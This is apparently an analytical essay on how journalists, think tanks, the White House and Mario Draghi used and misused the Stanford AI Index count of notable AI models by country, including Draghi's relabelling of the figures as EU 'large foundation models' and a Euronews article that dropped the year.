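Davies (2025) wrote in the Euronews article *Which country is winning the race to be the world's AI leader?* that the race was no longer between just two countries and that Europe was "also gaining ground". The evidence given for Europe was thin, consisting of Mistral's eighth place among developers and Luxembourg's lead in AI patents per person. Stanford HAI had counted fewer European models than the year before. The claim about new competitors had more support. Stanford HAI pointed to launches from the Middle East, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and its research director, Vanessa Parli, made a similar point to Wired, according to Mexico Business News' *China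 Catches Up to the United States in AI Race* (2025).

Axios and Davies both quoted Stanford as saying that "no one has a clear lead". Davies applied the remark to countries, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 40 models for the US and 15 for China. Axios placed it just after a passage about Meta, Anthropic and xAI catching up with OpenAI and Google, so Stanford may have been talking about companies.

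Other outlets treated the count as a distraction from China's progress. Fudzilla's *Stanford warns China's AI chase is nearly neck and neck* said that the "raw numbers mask the real story". A Nature news report, reprinted in Scientific American as *Where AI Is Now* (2025), said that the American lead in quality "has disappeared". That was roughly true on MMLU, but Stanford HAI still reported an eight-point US lead on MMMU.

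### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, though neither Axios nor Davies mentioned the restrictions. Supporters could cite the 40-to-15 count as a sign that the restrictions work, and critics could cite the benchmark scores in response.

The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says* drew on benchmark scores and training compute, and mentioned the count only near the end. It reported that Chinese researchers had found ways around the restrictions. It also quoted Stanford's finding that the training compute of the top ten Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year in the rest of the world since 2018. If both rates held for three years, training compute would grow 27-fold in China and 125-fold in the rest of the world.

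Slower growth in compute would be expected if the restrictions were limiting Chinese developers, though China's much lower private investment could have the same effect. The near-equal scores suggest Chinese developers were getting more performance from the chips they had. The count adds little to either argument because it gives a small specialised model the same weight as one trained on thousands of advanced chips.

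### Washington and the policy institutes

John Bailey (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the count in *The AI Race Accelerates* to describe the United States as "far surpassing" China and Europe. But he warned that the lead "may not remain uncontested" and called for rules that encourage innovation and investment. According to News From The States, experts told a congressional committee that the United States led "by a wide margin" in the number of leading AI models.

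Other testimony to Congress relied on different measures, some of them also from Epoch. In April 2025, Fist, of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, used Epoch's database of notable models to compare training runs for the House science committee. He estimated that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the type of chip DeepSeek had would have taken around 20,000 chips for three months, while DeepSeek-V3 needed about 2,000. A year later, in testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch's estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

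The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, also cites the AI Index, for a figure on global corporate investment. To argue that the EU is behind, the chapter compares private AI investment since 2013, which came to more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the EU.

Two prominent commentators were quoted alongside the count but did not rely on it. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reported the totals of 40 models for the US, 15 for China and three for Europe, then quoted David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who put the American lead in models at "maybe three to six months". Sacks thought the lead in chips was larger, with Nvidia about two years ahead of Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies considered worldwide adoption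 a "far more relevant" figure. He also credited export controls with keeping the largest AI supercomputers out of China, an argument about computing power that does not depend on how many notable models China released.

Investment and chips are better evidence for a lasting American lead than the count, which covers one year and cannot show whether a lead will last. Even Bailey did not claim that it would. The opposing view, that the count hid China's progress, has held up fairly well. The count did not measure how good each model was, and it missed many Chinese models. The later recount narrowed the American lead but did not remove it.

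### Coverage in China

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, left the comparison of model numbers out of its report on the 2025 edition. Ma (2025), in *港媒:美报告称,中国顶级AI模型正抹平与美差距*, relayed an article from Hong Kong's South China Morning Post and led with the narrowing performance gap between top Chinese and American models. Ma then gave China's shares of the world's AI papers (23.2%) and patents (69.7%), but mentioned model production only to list India as lagging in it. Ma also omitted the American lead in private investment.

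One article is weak evidence of how Chinese state media as a whole treated the count. But when CGTN and China Daily reported a ranking by number of models that July, they used the list of 1,509 large models, which put China first. Chinese academics were less selective. A Fudan University commentary cited the American and Chinese totals, and Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) described the AI Index as one of the most comprehensive publications in the field.

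### Mario Draghi's speeches

The best-known European use of the count came from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, who wrote a 2024 report for the EU on its competitiveness. At a conference in Brussels on 16 September 2025 marking the report's first anniversary, he said the EU was far behind "on the AI frontier". As evidence, he said the United States had produced 40 "large foundation models" the year before, China 15 and the EU three, according to the European Commission's transcript.

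Draghi presented Stanford's count for Europe as a count for the EU. This caused no error because all three European models were French. If one had been British, his figure would have been too high.

Calling the models "large foundation models" matters much more. Epoch's notable list includes some models that are neither large nor foundation models, and it omits many that are both. In Epoch's count of large-scale models, which is closer to what Draghi described, China is roughly level with the United States for 2024, while his figures put China far behind. The EU's total would probably also be higher than three, but still well below the US and Chinese totals.

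The footnote in the written version, Draghi's *High Level Conference* (2025), cites the 2024 AI Index, which came out in April 2024 and could not have contained a full count for that year. That edition lists 61 notable models from the United States, 21 from the EU and 15 from China for 2023, which puts the EU ahead of China, the opposite of Draghi's point. The numbers in the speech match the 2025 edition, so this looks like a citation error, but it makes the claim hard to check. The version published as Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, has no footnotes.

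Draghi used the figures again on 1 December 2025, at the opening of the academic year at the Politecnico di Milano. *Perchè l'Europa deve investire sull'AI* (Draghi, 2025), the Italian text of the speech, again applies them to large foundation models and the EU. LaPresse, an Italian news agency, translated the term into English as "major fundamental models", which has no established meaning in AI. Draghi gave the figures a larger role this time, presenting the gap as a repeat of the first digital revolution, when European productivity growth fell to about half the American rate, and warning that Europe risked stagnation if it did not close the gap.

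### An annual count without its year

In January 2026, *AI power play*, a Euronews article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, opened by stating that the United States "has produced 40 AI foundation models", China 15 and all of Europe three. It attached no year to the figures, so they read as all-time totals.

| Source | Models | European area | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, April 2025 | Notable | Europe | 2024 |
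| Draghi, September 2025 | Large foundation | EU | Last year |
| Draghi, December 2025 | Large foundation | EU | Last year |
| Batista Cabanas and Heinz, January 2026 | Foundation | All of Europe | None given |

The figures are far too low as all-time totals, since the 2024 edition of the AI Index listed 109 American foundation models for 2023 alone. Batista Cabanas and Heinz may have taken "foundation models" from Draghi's speech, because they quote him on the AI Act later in the article, although their "all of Europe" is closer to Stanford's wording. Leaving out the year makes Europe's position look worse than it was, because a continent that had only ever built three models would have almost no AI industry.

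### From three models to a weak Europe

Draghi and others treated the low European figure as a symptom of weak competitiveness and offered several explanations, most commonly a lack of investment. *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, called Europe's ranking "dismal" and gave investment as one reason. Batista Cabanas and Heinz put annual venture investment in AI at $60–70 billion in the United States and $7–8 billion in the EU.

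A shortage of money very likely limits how many companies can train expensive models. But private investment does not track the count closely:

| | Private AI investment, 2024 | Notable models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $109.1 billion | 40 |
| China | $9.3 billion | 15 |
| Britain | $4.5 billion | 0 |

China had more than a third as many models as the United States, with less than a tenth of the private investment. Public money, which these figures leave out, could explain some of the difference. Britain had about half of China's private investment but was credited with no models, probably because of how Stanford assigned Google DeepMind's models.

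Regulation is the other main explanation. Draghi blamed the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for raising the cost of data by about 20% compared with the United States, and asked the EU to pause the next stage of its AI Act. The AI Act can explain little of the 2024 figure. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told the congressional committee that it had been in effect for only about nine months, News From The States reported. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and Stanford still counted 25 European models for 2023, so the GDPR cannot account for a sudden fall. It may still have held back companies, since many of those 25 models probably came from universities.

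Draghi said in Milan that scrapping every rule that had slowed innovation would not be enough to close the gap. He said that only about 10% of the EU's public research spending takes place at the European level, where it could fund large programmes. He also said that nearly two-thirds of European start-ups now expand to the United States at the earliest funding stages, up from about a third five years earlier. This could directly lower Europe's count if founders build their models after they move.

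A region can also use AI widely while producing few notable models. In a McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI cites, 80% of respondents in Europe said their organisations used AI in 2024, compared with 82% in North America and 75% in Greater China. In official EU statistics cited by Draghi, adoption among small and medium-sized firms was lower, at 13% to 21%, though the two sources presumably cover very different kinds of company. Draghi also noted that European firms hold more than half of the world market for industrial automation, a strength that a count of notable models would not measure.

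Europe also has AI companies outside the count. Communications of the ACM lists DeepL, a German translation company; Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models; and Helsing, which develops AI for defence. Germany had no models in the 2024 count, so none of these companies added to it.

Batista Cabanas and Heinz also raise a narrower worry, that European businesses depend on language models that American and Chinese companies control. Europe's count of three is better evidence for this worry. Counting several more European models would not change that dependence much unless businesses chose to use them.
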